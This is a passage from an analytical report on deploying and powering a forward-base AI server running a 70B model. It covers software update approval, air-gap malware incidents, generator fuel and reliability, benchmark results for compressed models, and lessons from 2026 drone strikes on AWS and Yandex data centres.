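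Palantir's Apollo is a commercial system for managing software at many sites. A central hub tracks which versions each site runs and which rules apply there, for example that a database needs an upgrade first or that nobody may restart the server during an operation. A program at each site makes the permitted changes. Staff carry bundles of software into isolated networks, where Apollo manages the installation. Headquarters can recall a faulty release, but a disconnected site can't act on the order until it arrives.

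The choice depends mostly on how many servers the army has. Zarf is enough for a few identical ones, and anyone can inspect its code. With hundreds of servers in different states, central tracking becomes very valuable, but buying it from Palantir makes the army more dependent on one company for its updates as well as its applications.

Either way, headquarters needs to know what is at each base. With an up-to-date inventory, an official could answer Chilton's question from 2008 in minutes, and find every server with a newly disclosed flaw without calling anyone. The inventory becomes unreliable when bases go offline and administrators make repairs they can't report. Couriers should bring back a status report from each base. Moving the report from a classified network to a less secret one is harder than moving software in the other direction, because someone has to check that the report contains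 nothing secret.

### Who has to approve an update

Under the Pentagon's older Risk Management Framework, an official examined a system's security and granted an authorization to operate. The Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, criticised that framework for its static checklists and manual processes when it announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct as a replacement in September 2025. The new construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. It also encourages officials to reuse one another's assessments, so a division shouldn't have to repeat the review of a container that another has approved.

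In GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, described the overhaul as a work in progress.

The new approach only partly fits a forward AI server. In the operations phase, real-time dashboards and alerts are supposed to show threats as they appear. A disconnected server can't send data to a dashboard in Washington, so the authorizing official has to decide in advance how long the server may run without reporting.

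The Department of War's rules for building and managing software also changed on 8 September, when its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect. It requires a bill of materials for custom software and a risk assessment of third-party and open-source components, including possible foreign influence, according to ExecutiveGov. Assessing vLLM will take a lot of work because it has hundreds of contributors.

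The instruction also requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety, and requires developers to record which models and versions they used, as Harper reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). AI can draft an urgent repair in minutes, so human review may take most of the preparation time, but it is worth keeping for software that will be hard to recall.

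The Pentagon's acquisition rules, which DAU's *Software Acquisition* reproduces, call for timely updates against security flaws, outside the normal release cycle if needed. They require new capabilities at least once a year.

Army approval depends heavily on the pipeline, the automatic tools that build, test and package software. Under the Department of the Army's *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification* (2024), a review board certifies a pipeline that has control gates, which are automatic checks that can stop a release. The authorizing official can adjust the gates for different missions. For a forward base, that official might accept a minor known flaw to deliver a fix for a serious one. A later memo, the Department of the Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025), covers who makes such decisions for networks in the field.

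Getting code to the Army can be slow even before anyone approves it. Officials cited in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) said this took days, weeks or months for some larger programs. Chiulli admitted that the Army had previously done "weird janky things" to bring in new software. Chiulli's AI-based Gatekeeper project, due to start on 23 October, aims to accredit companies' code in minutes.

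If Gatekeeper cut the 25 days for approval and signing in the slow repair almost to zero, the total would fall from 60 days to about 35, and the average number of open flaws from two to about 1.2. The convoy would then account for most of the remaining delay. The announcement describes a goal and gives no measured results. Faster approval is safe only if the AI checker is reliable, because a checker that wrongly approves hostile code could deliver it to many bases at once.

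### Does an air gap make patching less urgent?

An air gap arguably helps make up for slow patching, because it keeps out attackers on the internet. If nine of the 12 serious flaws a year needed an outside connection, only three would still matter. With a 60-day patching delay, the average number of these flaws unpatched at any time would fall from two to 0.5, the same reduction as cutting the delay to 15 days.

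Updates carry risks too. If each one had a 2% chance of breaking the server, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 22% with 12 separate updates, compared with 8% with four quarterly ones. Every delivery is also another chance for malware to enter. An administrator may therefore be right to leave a working server alone during a battle.

But an air gap protects a server only if soldiers follow the rules about drives, and some don't. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026) reports the Japanese army's findings, published in September 2026, on an infected USB drive at its regional headquarters in Itami. A soldier had brought in the drive against the rules, and the headquarters registered it as official equipment during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake. From April 2024, staff used it on systems, including some with no internet connection, and skipped the required virus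 checks. Nobody noticed the malware until February 2025.

Accounts of the damage differ. According to CyberInsider, a Nikkei investigation based on leaked documents found that the incident affected more than 50 computers, some of them used for classified command and control. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) reports that Nikkei linked the drives to Chinese hacking operations, but the defence ministry has not confirmed a Chinese origin. The ministry described the malware as an old type that only copies itself, and found no spread to other systems and no leak. Japan's defence minister also said that the system had suffered no real effect, according to CNA's *日自衛隊隨身碟藏中國病毒* (2026). Nikkei may have counted every computer that the drives were connected to, which would explain part of the difference.

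Even by the ministry's account, the drive was used for about ten months on systems that were supposed to be isolated. The earthquake matters because people in a hurry, as soldiers at a forward base often are, use whatever drive is at hand.

Attackers also keep building tools for this route. SC Media's *GoldenJackal threat group targets air-gapped government systems* describes malware aimed at isolated machines in two European government offices. IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* reports a USB worm that runs only on computers in Thailand, and suggests that its makers may be targeting isolated government systems. An insider can steal data without malware. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* notes that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, was suspected of copying entire databases to removable media despite the measures that followed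 agent.btz. Manning later admitted to leaking the files.

Patching protects against attackers who need a flaw to get further into the system. A soldier with a tablet and few permissions could use an unpatched flaw to gain control of the server, and malware on a drive often needs one to get into the rest of the system. Patching would not have stopped Manning, who already had permission to read the material. Access limits and logs are the right defences against that kind of insider.

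It is therefore sensible to prioritize flaws by who can reach them. If an attacker can exploit a flaw through a tablet or an incoming file, the patch should be delivered before the next scheduled update, even to an air-gapped server. A flaw that can be exploited only over an internet connection can normally wait for that update, unless the base plans to connect the server sooner. No patch should wait indefinitely, because a server that falls a year behind will need many changes at once, and installing them together is more likely to cause a failure.

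Write-once discs are safer than thumb drives for these deliveries because malware can't write stolen files onto a finished disc. A dual-layer Blu-ray disc holds 50 GB, enough for a 4-bit 70B model. The disc can still bring malware in, so the base has to check signatures before it opens anything, and it should destroy the disc after use.

Until the repair arrives, headquarters can often send an order, such as to turn off video or close an unused connection. A 1,000-byte message takes about three seconds over the same slow radio. The order also needs a signature, or an enemy could use false orders to switch off the server's features one by one.

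## Running a 70B server on a generator

The fuel a generator needs depends mostly on the server it powers, so the calculations below cover two servers of very different size. One is a small server that runs a 4-bit 70B model for about ten users. The other has eight B300 processors, like the systems in Palantir's reference design.

### A power budget for two machines

The small server needs about 80 GB of graphics memory for the weights and the users' text. NVIDIA lists the RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q card at 96 GB and 300 W. One card is enough, but a second lets an administrator test an update while the old version keeps running. Dell's *PowerEdge XR-Series* describes a rugged server, the XR7620, that takes two cards of up to 350 W each. Two 300 W cards draw 600 W. The ordinary processors, memory, disks and fans might add 500 W, and the power supply might waste another 100 W, for a total of 1.2 kW.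 The 500 W and 100 W figures are estimates, but the total is consistent with the 1,100 to 1,800 W power supplies that Dell offers for this server.

NVIDIA lists the power consumption of its eight-processor DGX B300 as 14.5 kW. A separate data sheet (NVIDIA, 2025) lists 15.1 kW for the version with its own power supplies, and a power budget should use the higher number. The listed heat output of 49,476 British thermal units an hour also equals 14.5 kW, and the cooling has to remove all of it.

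The table assumes that a cooling unit needs 1 kW of electricity to remove 3 kW of heat. It also allows for network equipment and for losses in power conditioning.

| | Small server | DGX B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer at full load | 1.2 kW | 15.1 kW |
| Network and conditioning losses | 0.2 kW | 1.5 kW |
| Cooling | 0.5 kW | 5.5 kW |
| Total | 1.9 kW | 22.1 kW |
| Energy per day (total × 24 hours) | 46 kWh | 530 kWh |

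These totals are near the upper end, because few bases will keep a server busy all night. Hot weather would raise them. If the cooling unit removed only 2 kW of heat per kilowatt of electricity, the larger machine would need about 25 kW. The small server may not need a cooling unit in a mild climate, since Dell rates the series for air between −5 and 55 °C. A full load of graphics processors may lower the upper limit. The DGX B300 needs air between 10 and 30 °C.

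### From kilowatt-hours to litres

The US military's standard medium-sized generators come from the engine maker Cummins. Cummins' *AMMPS Advanced Medium Mobile Power Sources* (2019) gives their fuel consumption at full load only: 0.43 US gallons (1.63 litres) an hour for the 5 kW model and 2.46 gallons (9.3 litres) for the 30 kW model. An engine at part load burns less, but not in proportion. Cummins' *Generator set data sheet* (2017), for a commercial 60 kW machine, gives 5.0 gallons an hour at full load, 3.6 at three-quarters, 2.7 at half and 1.6 at a quarter. If the military models behave similarly, the calculation for the DGX B300 is:

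1. The load is 22.1 kW, about three-quarters of what a 30 kW generator can supply.
2. At three-quarters load, the engine burns 3.6/5.0, or 72%, of its full-load fuel.
3. 72% of 9.3 litres is 6.7 litres an hour.
4. Over 24 hours, that comes to about 160 litres.

The small server puts a 38% load on a 5 kW generator, which then burns fuel at about 43% of its full-load rate. That is 0.7 litres an hour, or 17 litres a day, less than one standard 20-litre jerrycan. The larger server needs eight jerrycans a day.

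Marine Corps Systems Command's *Generator Set, 30 kW, 60 Hz, AMMPS, Skid Mounted* lists a 16.7-gallon tank and an average consumption of 1.59 gallons an hour, or 144 litres a day, but not the corresponding load. At 6.7 litres an hour, a full tank lasts a little over nine hours, so somebody has to refuel the generator in the middle of every night or connect a larger tank.

A generator that is too large for its load wastes fuel. If the small server were the only load on a 30 kW generator, the engine would run at about 6% of its capacity and burn roughly 35 litres a day, twice as much as the 5 kW model. But if a larger generator is already running for the radios and lights, it is usually better to connect the server to it, because this adds only about 12 litres a day.

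Oversizing the generator adds much less to the larger machine's fuel use. On a 60 kW generator the machine would use about 170 litres a day, only 10 more than on the 30 kW one. Marine Corps Systems Command's *Generator Set, 60 kW, 60 Hz, AMMPS, Skid Mounted* lists a 34.7-gallon tank, which would last about 18 hours, so one refuelling a day would nearly be enough.

### What it costs to bring the fuel

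The casualty figures usually cited for fuel convoys come from *Sustain the Mission Project*, a September 2009 report by the US Army Environmental Policy Institute that covers fiscal year 2007. The institute calculated 0.042 casualties (people killed or wounded) per fuel convoy in Afghanistan, or one for every 24 convoys, and 0.026 in Iraq.

Suppose a convoy delivers 95,000 litres of fuel in ten tankers. A DGX B300 running all year uses about 58,000 litres, or 0.6 of a convoy. At the Afghan rate, that is 0.026 casualties a year for one machine and 2.6 for a hundred. A hundred small servers would account for about 0.27 a year, or one every three or four years.

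The Afghan and Iraqi convoys faced mainly roadside bombs and ambushes. Drones now attack trucks well behind the front, as in Ukraine, so the rate in a war between large armies could be far higher. Armies respond by sending smaller loads more often. The ratio between the two machines is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Sending forward a machine ten times larger than the troops need exposes drivers to about ten times the risk.

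### How the power fails

Running out of fuel is the simplest way for a generator to fail, but dirty fuel is one of the hardest problems to deal with. Water gets into tanks through condensation and rain, microbes grow where the water meets the fuel, and old containers shed rust and sand. All of it collects in the filters until the engine loses power or stops. Cleaning one generator doesn't help much if its next can of fuel comes from the same contaminated tanker.

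Generators also need regular maintenance. Cummins specifies checks of up to 20 minutes after every 24 hours of running, and a full service every 500 hours for the 5 kW model and every 750 hours for the 30 kW model. With continuous running, the 5 kW model needs a service about every three weeks and the 30 kW model about every month. Cummins says the oil and filter change takes 20 minutes, but the engine has to be off, so a base with only one generator will lose power each time.

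**Low load.** A diesel engine with too little load runs cool and doesn't burn all its fuel, and the residue collects in the cylinders and exhaust. Mechanics call this wet stacking. The U.S. Army's *TM 9-6115-729-10*, the manual for a 100 kW generator, recommends a load of 80%, sets a minimum of 25% to 30%, and tells operators to run underloaded engines at full load for a few hours every 300 hours. *The Impact Of Generator Set Underloading* (Jabeck, 2013), written for the manufacturer Caterpillar, warns that loads below 30% can cause power loss, faster wear and unplanned failures.

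The older evidence is less alarming. Surosky (1984), in *The Effects of Long Term High Idle Operation on Diesel Engines*, reviewed the literature and the US military's defect reports since 1970 and interviewed users and manufacturers. Surosky found that low load was only a nuisance for most military engines, leaving carbon in the exhaust and unburned fuel around the engine. The exceptions were some engines in the 15 and 30 kW sets, which discharged lubricating oil even at moderate temperatures. Armies have since replaced those engines, and Surosky ran no endurance tests, so the study can't show how low load affects a modern engine. Jabeck also partly agrees with Surosky, accepting that a well-maintained engine can run at light load for long periods without harm if operators regularly make it work harder. Jabeck recommends half an hour at 30% load or more for every four hours of light load.

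If a small server were the only load on a 30 kW generator, someone would have to add another 7 kW of useful load, such as heating water or charging batteries, for nearly three hours every day.

**Load swings.** Graphics processors can go from idle to full power in a fraction of a second when several questions arrive together. A diesel engine responds more slowly, so the voltage and frequency sag until it catches up. If the DGX B300 idled at 4 kW and jumped to 15 kW, the step would be more than a third of a 30 kW generator's capacity. A deep enough sag can make a computer's power supplies cut out. Batteries in the power conditioning normally absorb the jump, and administrators can also cap the processors' power. The server edition of the 96 GB card has a listed power range of 400 to 600 W. A larger generator would handle the step more easily, but it would run at an even lower load on quiet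 nights, which makes wet stacking worse.

The computer can overheat if cooling fails while it still has power. When the generator stops, the computer usually stops too, so it can't overheat. A 20-foot container holds about 33 cubic metres of air, which takes about 40 kilojoules to warm by 1 °C. At 15.1 kW, the DGX B300 would warm that air from 22 °C to its 30 °C limit in around 21 seconds. Metal and walls also absorb heat, so the crew might have a few minutes. The small server would take over four minutes to cause the same rise even if only the air absorbed heat, and Dell's temperature limit is much higher.

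If the generator stops and a backup battery powers the DGX B300 but not its cooling unit, the server will overheat while the crew is busy with the generator. The battery has to power both, or the server has to shut itself down within a minute or two.

(Enemy strikes on the generator or its fuel would have the same effects as a breakdown, but would take longer to repair.)

### What a sudden stop does

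The weights usually survive a power cut because the server only reads them. Files that the server is writing when the power fails are more vulnerable. The document index may be left half updated, and an administrator then has to repair or rebuild it. The last few seconds of the activity log may be missing. Good server disks contain capacitors that let them finish a write, and modern file systems keep a journal of unfinished changes, so a single power cut rarely ruins a disk.

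If the power fails suddenly, the server loses everything in working memory. A mechanic halfway through a conversation has to start again unless the tablet or the server saved the text. The biggest loss is likely to be a long job, such as retraining an adapter. If the software saves its progress every hour, a sudden stop loses half an hour of work on average. If it doesn't save progress, the whole job has to start over.

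Reloading the model is quick. A fast disk that reads 5 GB a second loads the 37 GB of 4-bit weights in about seven seconds, and an older one that reads 0.5 GB a second takes 74. The rest of the restart takes longer because the server has to test its memory, start the operating system, unlock its disks (which may need a person with a key) and prepare the serving software. Five to 15 minutes is a reasonable planning figure for the whole restart.

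Short power cuts therefore keep the model offline for far longer than the cuts themselves last. A hundred ten-second interruptions in a year add up to about 17 minutes without electricity. If the server takes ten minutes to restart after each one, the troops lose the model for almost 17 hours.

### Two generators and one fuel supply

Suppose a generator is available 98% of the time. It is then out of action for 2% of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 175 hours. With two generators, either of which can carry the load, the server loses power only when both are down. If their failures are independent, that happens 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, or about 3.5 hours a year, which is 98% less downtime than with one generator.

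But the two generators probably draw fuel from the same tank. If a fuel shortage or contamination stops every generator on the base for 1% of the year, that adds about 88 hours of downtime.

| Generators | Hours lost per year, independent failures only | With a shared fuel fault 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 175 | 261 |
| Two | 3.5 | 91 |
| Three | 0.07 | 88 |

The second generator is still worth having because it cuts the total from 261 hours to 91. A third would weigh as much as each of the others but save only about three hours a year. Halving the fuel faults would save 44 hours a year.

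A small separate store of fuel is a much cheaper way to deal with the shared fault. If the 88 hours came all at once, the small server would need 62 litres, which fits in four jerrycans, and the DGX B300 would need about 580 litres, or three large drums. The fuel has to come from a different delivery, and somebody has to test it and replace it before it goes stale.

Other shared causes of failure would worsen the calculated result just as much, such as one cable from both generators to the shelter, one switch, or one mechanic who fits the same wrong part to both generators. The DGX B300 avoids the single switch. It has 12 power supplies and needs only six, so each generator can feed half of them, and the server keeps running if one generator stops. Running both generators all day burns about 30 litres more fuel than running one near its best load.

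The 98% figure is an assumption, and an annual total doesn't show how long each outage lasts. The 175 hours of outage could be a single week spent waiting for an engine part, or a half-hour stop almost every day. A battery can cover the half-hour stops but not the week-long outage.

### Remedies and their price

The next table compares the main remedies. It assumes rugged batteries that store 100 watt-hours per kilogram and cost $1,000 per kWh, and solar panels that produce 1 kWh per square metre on a good day. The generator weights are Cummins' figures for the 5 and 30 kW models.

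| Remedy | Small server | DGX B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery for 15 minutes | 0.5 kWh, 5 kg, $500 | 5.5 kWh, 55 kg, $5,500 |
| Battery for an 8-hour night | 15 kWh, 150 kg, $15,000 | 177 kWh, 1.8 tonnes, $177,000 |
| Second generator | 354 kg | 1,005 kg |
| Separate fuel for 88 hours | 62 litres | 580 litres |
| Solar panels for a full day's energy | 46 m² | 530 m² |

The 15-minute battery is the best value in the table. It keeps the server running through short interruptions, absorbs load swings and gives a standby generator time to start. If the generator doesn't start, the server can still close its files and shut down properly.

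A battery that lasts the night also lets the generator stop. With enough storage, a 5 kW generator could run at 80% load for only about 11.5 hours a day. This saves little fuel, perhaps two litres a day, but it halves the engine hours and so the number of services. The generator is also silent for half the day, which makes the base harder to find. The 30 kW model makes 70 decibels at seven metres, and an enemy can listen for it or look for its heat.

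**Linked generators.** A microgrid is a small power network that can run without a public supply. The US military's tactical microgrid standard, MIL-STD-3071, defines common messages so that generators, batteries and distribution boxes from different manufacturers can work together. Generators from one manufacturer can already do much of this. Cummins' *Rugged Mobile Power (RMP)* (2025) describes a control system that links up to six 30 or 60 kW generators, starts or stops them as demand changes, and can connect to solar panels and batteries. One generator then runs near its best load while the others are off, and any of them can take over.

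The main drawbacks are weight and work. The Marine Corps notes that a 30 kW generator needs a forklift. Linking generators also gives an intruder a new way in, because the controls can start and stop generators when they receive commands over a network. The generators' control network should be as hard to reach from a tablet as the management controller is.

**Load shedding** means switching off the least important equipment when power runs short. It costs almost nothing, but somebody has to set the order in advance, and a language model will rarely rank above radios or medical equipment. Turning off one of the small server's two cards saves about 0.4 kW including cooling, a fifth of the total. Pausing a retraining job also saves power without affecting users.

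**Solar** suits the small server in sunny places. The server would need 46 square metres of panels, enough to cover the roofs of about three 20-foot containers, and a battery for the night. In a northern European winter, the panels might yield a fifth as much or less. The DGX B300 would need panels covering the area of two tennis courts, which would be easy to see from a drone and hard to move quickly. For both servers, it makes more sense to use solar to stretch the fuel than to replace it.

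### Microreactors

Microreactors are small nuclear reactors that a truck or aircraft could carry, at least in parts. In principle, they would end most fuel deliveries for years. Project Pele, the Pentagon's mobile prototype, is designed to produce 1 to 5 megawatts. Even the lower figure is 45 times what the DGX B300 needs with its cooling, so nobody would deploy a microreactor for one server. A microreactor's output is a closer match for the 2.2-megawatt installation that Armada offers.

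An executive order of May 2025 required the Army to have a reactor running at a base in the United States by the end of September 2028. *90 Days No Help* (Trevithick, October 2026) reported that officials see new reactors as one of the keys to keeping American bases running in a crisis. That makes them a plan for large bases at home. A reactor at a forward base would raise harder problems, because it would be an obvious target for enemy drones and the army couldn't simply abandon it in a retreat. A forward AI server will therefore run on diesel for at least the next few years.

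### Falling back to a smaller model

A base that is short of power could also keep a lighter model running, either one with fewer parameters or a more heavily compressed version of the same model. If the lighter model runs on the same server, the fans, memory and CPUs still draw perhaps 500 W, so most of the saving comes from moving the work to a smaller computer and switching the server off.

With a small enough computer, a smaller model may not be necessary. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop machine with a 240 W power supply, has 128 GB of memory, enough for the 4-bit 70B model and ten users' text. It would be slow, because a conventional model has to read all its weights for every token, and this machine reads 273 GB a second. With 37 GB of weights, it can produce at most seven tokens a second for one user, so a 300-token answer takes about 40 seconds. With ten users at once, the same answer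 takes a minute and a half, which is tolerable for a question about a hydraulic fault. A 58 kg battery would run the computer for a day, but the computer isn't built for dust and rough roads.

The case against light models comes largely from *WARBENCH*, a benchmark published by Li, Wang and colleagues in March 2026. It tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Military law experts wrote checklists, and three large language models used them to score the answers. Decision quality, scored from 0 to 1, covers the choice of targets, the use of forces, timing and protecting one's own troops. Compliance is the share of legal tests on which the model's recommendation respected the laws of war.

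The quantization test covered only three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, running on a gaming laptop:

| Model | Decision quality at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | Compliance at 16 / 8 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 / 0.18 / 0.12 | 35% / 23.5% / 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 / 0.18 / 0.15 | 38.5% / 27% / 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 / 0.15 / 0.10 | 31% / 19% / 7.5% |

Compliance falls steeply but steadily, by about 12 points at each step. Decision quality falls faster in the second step than in the first, so it better fits Li and colleagues' description of a catastrophic collapse with a cliff at 4 bits.

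These numbers are weak evidence about a 70B model. All three models were already so poor at 16 bits that no commander should have used them, and larger models usually tolerate compression better. The 8B model that Egashira and colleagues compressed scored almost as well as before on a general knowledge test, but such a test may miss the kind of legal judgement that suffered most in WARBENCH. An army that plans to use a 4-bit 70B model for tactical advice should run a test like WARBENCH on that model in advance, because it can't do so properly during a power cut.

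The gap between large and small models is better supported. The three large open models in the benchmark complied in 76% to 82% of the tests, compared with 31% to 38.5% for the small ones before any compression. This result also needs some caution, because all three judges were among the models tested. But when the judges used the experts' checklists, they agreed with human experts on 85% to 93% of a sample of 27 scenarios, and an error of that size could not produce so wide a gap.

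Asking a model to reason step by step raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do it. Qwen3.5-4B's compliance rose from 38.5% to 42.4%, which is far from enough, and the extra tokens take time and electricity.

Missing information can do as much harm as a weaker model. When Li and colleagues removed 60% of the sentences from the scenarios, the best model's decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.52. When they replaced 40% of the facts with conflicting reports, it fell to 0.48. A base that shuts off its sensors and data links to keep the AI server running may therefore be cutting power to the wrong equipment.

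Whether a smaller model is an acceptable fallback depends on the job. A laptop-sized model such as EdgeRunner 20B could keep answering a mechanic's questions from the manuals, but advice on targets should stop when the main model does. The tablets need to show which model is answering, because the small model's answers will sound just as confident. The base should also keep a plain keyword search of its documents that works without any model.

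## Drone strikes on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware). In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex. These data centres were large, fixed buildings, so only some of the lessons apply to a container at a base.

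### How the damage spread at Amazon

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, divides its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones. The zones are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections, and those in the same region all lie within 100 km of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). A customer who keeps copies in two zones should be safe from a fire in one of them.

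The first strike came at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire in a UAE zone that Amazon labels mec1-az2. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes Amazon updates reporting that the fire department shut off the building's power and backup generators while it fought the fire. Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. At some sites, water from the firefighting damaged equipment that the drones had missed. Amazon also had to repair the cooling and check its stored data for damage.

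In Bahrain, a drone exploded near an Amazon data centre. One zone still had a long power cut and connection problems, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

The strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones. CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* reported that on the Monday about ten services in the region were down, another 20 were running badly and 50 more had some problem. Several large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing firm Careem had disruptions. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans were designed for only one zone failing at a time. Customers were responsible for their own backups in other regions.

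### The data Amazon could not restore

Amazon at first expected the recovery to take at least a day. Its main storage service soon began to accept new data, but still couldn't reliably return what customers had stored before the strikes, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. Later in March, drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain region again (Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026)), so some of the damage there may date from after 1 March.

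On 15 September, AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in mec1-az2 or only in the Bahrain region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones, which was more than AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. A customer who followed the usual advice and kept copies in two Bahrain zones could therefore still have lost all of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* understates the damage by describing it as the loss of data at two facilities, because Bahrain is a whole region.

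Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS is still trying to recover data from the second damaged UAE zone.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted US military work. DefenseScoop asked Amazon whether the three sites hosted such work, and a spokesperson did not directly answer. An Air Force contractor told the publication that sensitive government workloads stay in US-only facilities, but that some contractor data may have been affected. A data centre can evidently become a target because an enemy believes it serves an army, and an enemy would already know that a server container on a military base does.

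### Three Yandex sites in four nights

Ukraine struck Yandex's data centres in Sasovo on the night of 7 October, in Kaluga the next night and in Vladimir on the night of 10 October. These dates come from *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), a feature that the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza took from the science publication T-invariant. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The three sites, half of Yandex's six, are more than 200 km apart, much farther than the zones of an AWS region.

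Yandex's data centres in Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely, and the one in Kaluga lost part of its equipment, according to company statements in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). People lost access to email, taxis and payments, and some users said they couldn't reach their money. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also lists problems at an airport, on news sites and with glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes. The outages reached at least six other countries.

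In November, Yandex said it had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and that the rest was permanently lost. Customers who had used its backup tools lost no data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates from the company's 2025 results that the missing 2.84% could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes. Experts cited by the newspaper Kommersant expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months.

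Smoke may have been as dangerous as the explosions. Yandex cools many of its servers with filtered outside air. Soot that gets through the filters settles on the circuit boards, where its carbon can conduct electricity between closely spaced contacts and cause short circuits. Smoke can also corrode the metal. Four specialists who described this to T-invariant were convinced that Yandex had lost a lot of computing capacity, and the publication concluded that the company's three supercomputers were probably badly damaged.

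Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports that Yandex later said the supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to new sites. Yandex's account is probably better evidence than the specialists', because Yandex could inspect the machines while the specialists were reasoning from the cooling design, but the company had a commercial reason to reassure people. Whichever account is right, soot is a danger to a small forward server in a mild climate, which can run on outside air without a cooling unit. A closed cooling system that recirculates the air inside the shelter keeps most smoke out but uses more power.

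### What carries over to a container

The Council on Foreign Relations attributes data centres' vulnerability to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. A typical data centre covers about 9,300 square metres, roughly 600 times the floor area of a 20-foot container. A container is also movable and far cheaper to replace, but its systems are just as interdependent and stand closer together.

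| Stage | Amazon's data centres | A container at a base |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The drones damaged buildings but did not destroy everything inside | A direct hit would probably destroy the server |
| Power | The strikes disrupted the supply, and firefighters shut off more of it | Fragments could hit the generator, its fuel or the cable |
| Fire | Local firefighters responded | A few soldiers have extinguishers, with fuel and batteries nearby |
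| Water and smoke | Water damaged some equipment | A gas extinguisher avoids water damage, but smoke can still get in |
| Replacement | Work continued after six months | A spare could arrive in days, if the army has one and has kept a copy of the data |

The base is also much closer to the enemy. Long-range drones often cost less than $50,000 (Stein, 2026, *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*). Within 10 or 20 km of the front, soldiers can use small piloted drones that cost a few hundred dollars, so even a cheap server is worth attacking.

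An Iranian missile and drone attack on 28 February 2026 destroyed US Navy facilities in Manama, Bahrain, and missiles later put the air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar out of action, according to *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases* (Turse, 2026). Iran has since attacked both again. These attacks show that a command centre full of computers is a priority target, and that air defences can fail to protect it even at a large American base. They don't show what a drone alone would do to a shelter, because missiles carry much larger warheads than most drones. In October the Pentagon asked for advice on new materials to protect its bases, which suggests that it isn't satisfied with its current ones.

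Mobility helps only if the server moves before the enemy finds it and sends a weapon. Each move also interrupts service. If packing, driving and restarting took two hours, a server that moved every day would be offline about 8% of the time.

### Heat, noise and radio

An enemy can use a thermal camera, a microphone or a radio receiver to look for a forward AI server. How easily the enemy finds it depends a good deal on the server's size.

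**Heat.** A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and nearly all of it ends up as heat, either at the generator or at the shelter. The small server's generator burns 0.7 litres an hour, producing about 7 kW of heat, while the DGX B300's burns 6.7 litres an hour, producing 67 kW. An idling heavy truck gives off around 30 kW, so the small server is hard to pick out on a base with vehicles. The larger one is easier to notice because it gives off as much heat as two trucks idling all night in the same place, which few trucks do. Insulated screens and a roof over the exhaust can hide the hottest parts from above, but they don't reduce the total heat released.

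In open air, sound falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The 30 kW generator produces 70 decibels at seven metres, which falls to 50 at 70 metres and 30 at 700 metres, about the level of quiet countryside at night. The danger is therefore mainly that nearby patrols and hidden sensors will detect it by sound.

An attacker can locate a radio transmitter with two receivers in different places. Each measures the direction of the signal, and the transmitter lies where the two lines cross. An error of one degree at 10 km shifts the line by about 175 metres, which is too imprecise to hit a container but narrows the area a drone operator has to search. Disconnected operation helps because the server itself doesn't need to transmit, but tablets on a wireless network and the link to headquarters do. The base can connect fixed users by cable and place the outside antenna several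 hundred metres from the shelter, so that a strike on the antenna misses the server.

The server adds little to the radio signals coming from a base that already has a command post, but if the server sits beside that post, a strike aimed at the commanders will hit it too.

### The case for many small servers

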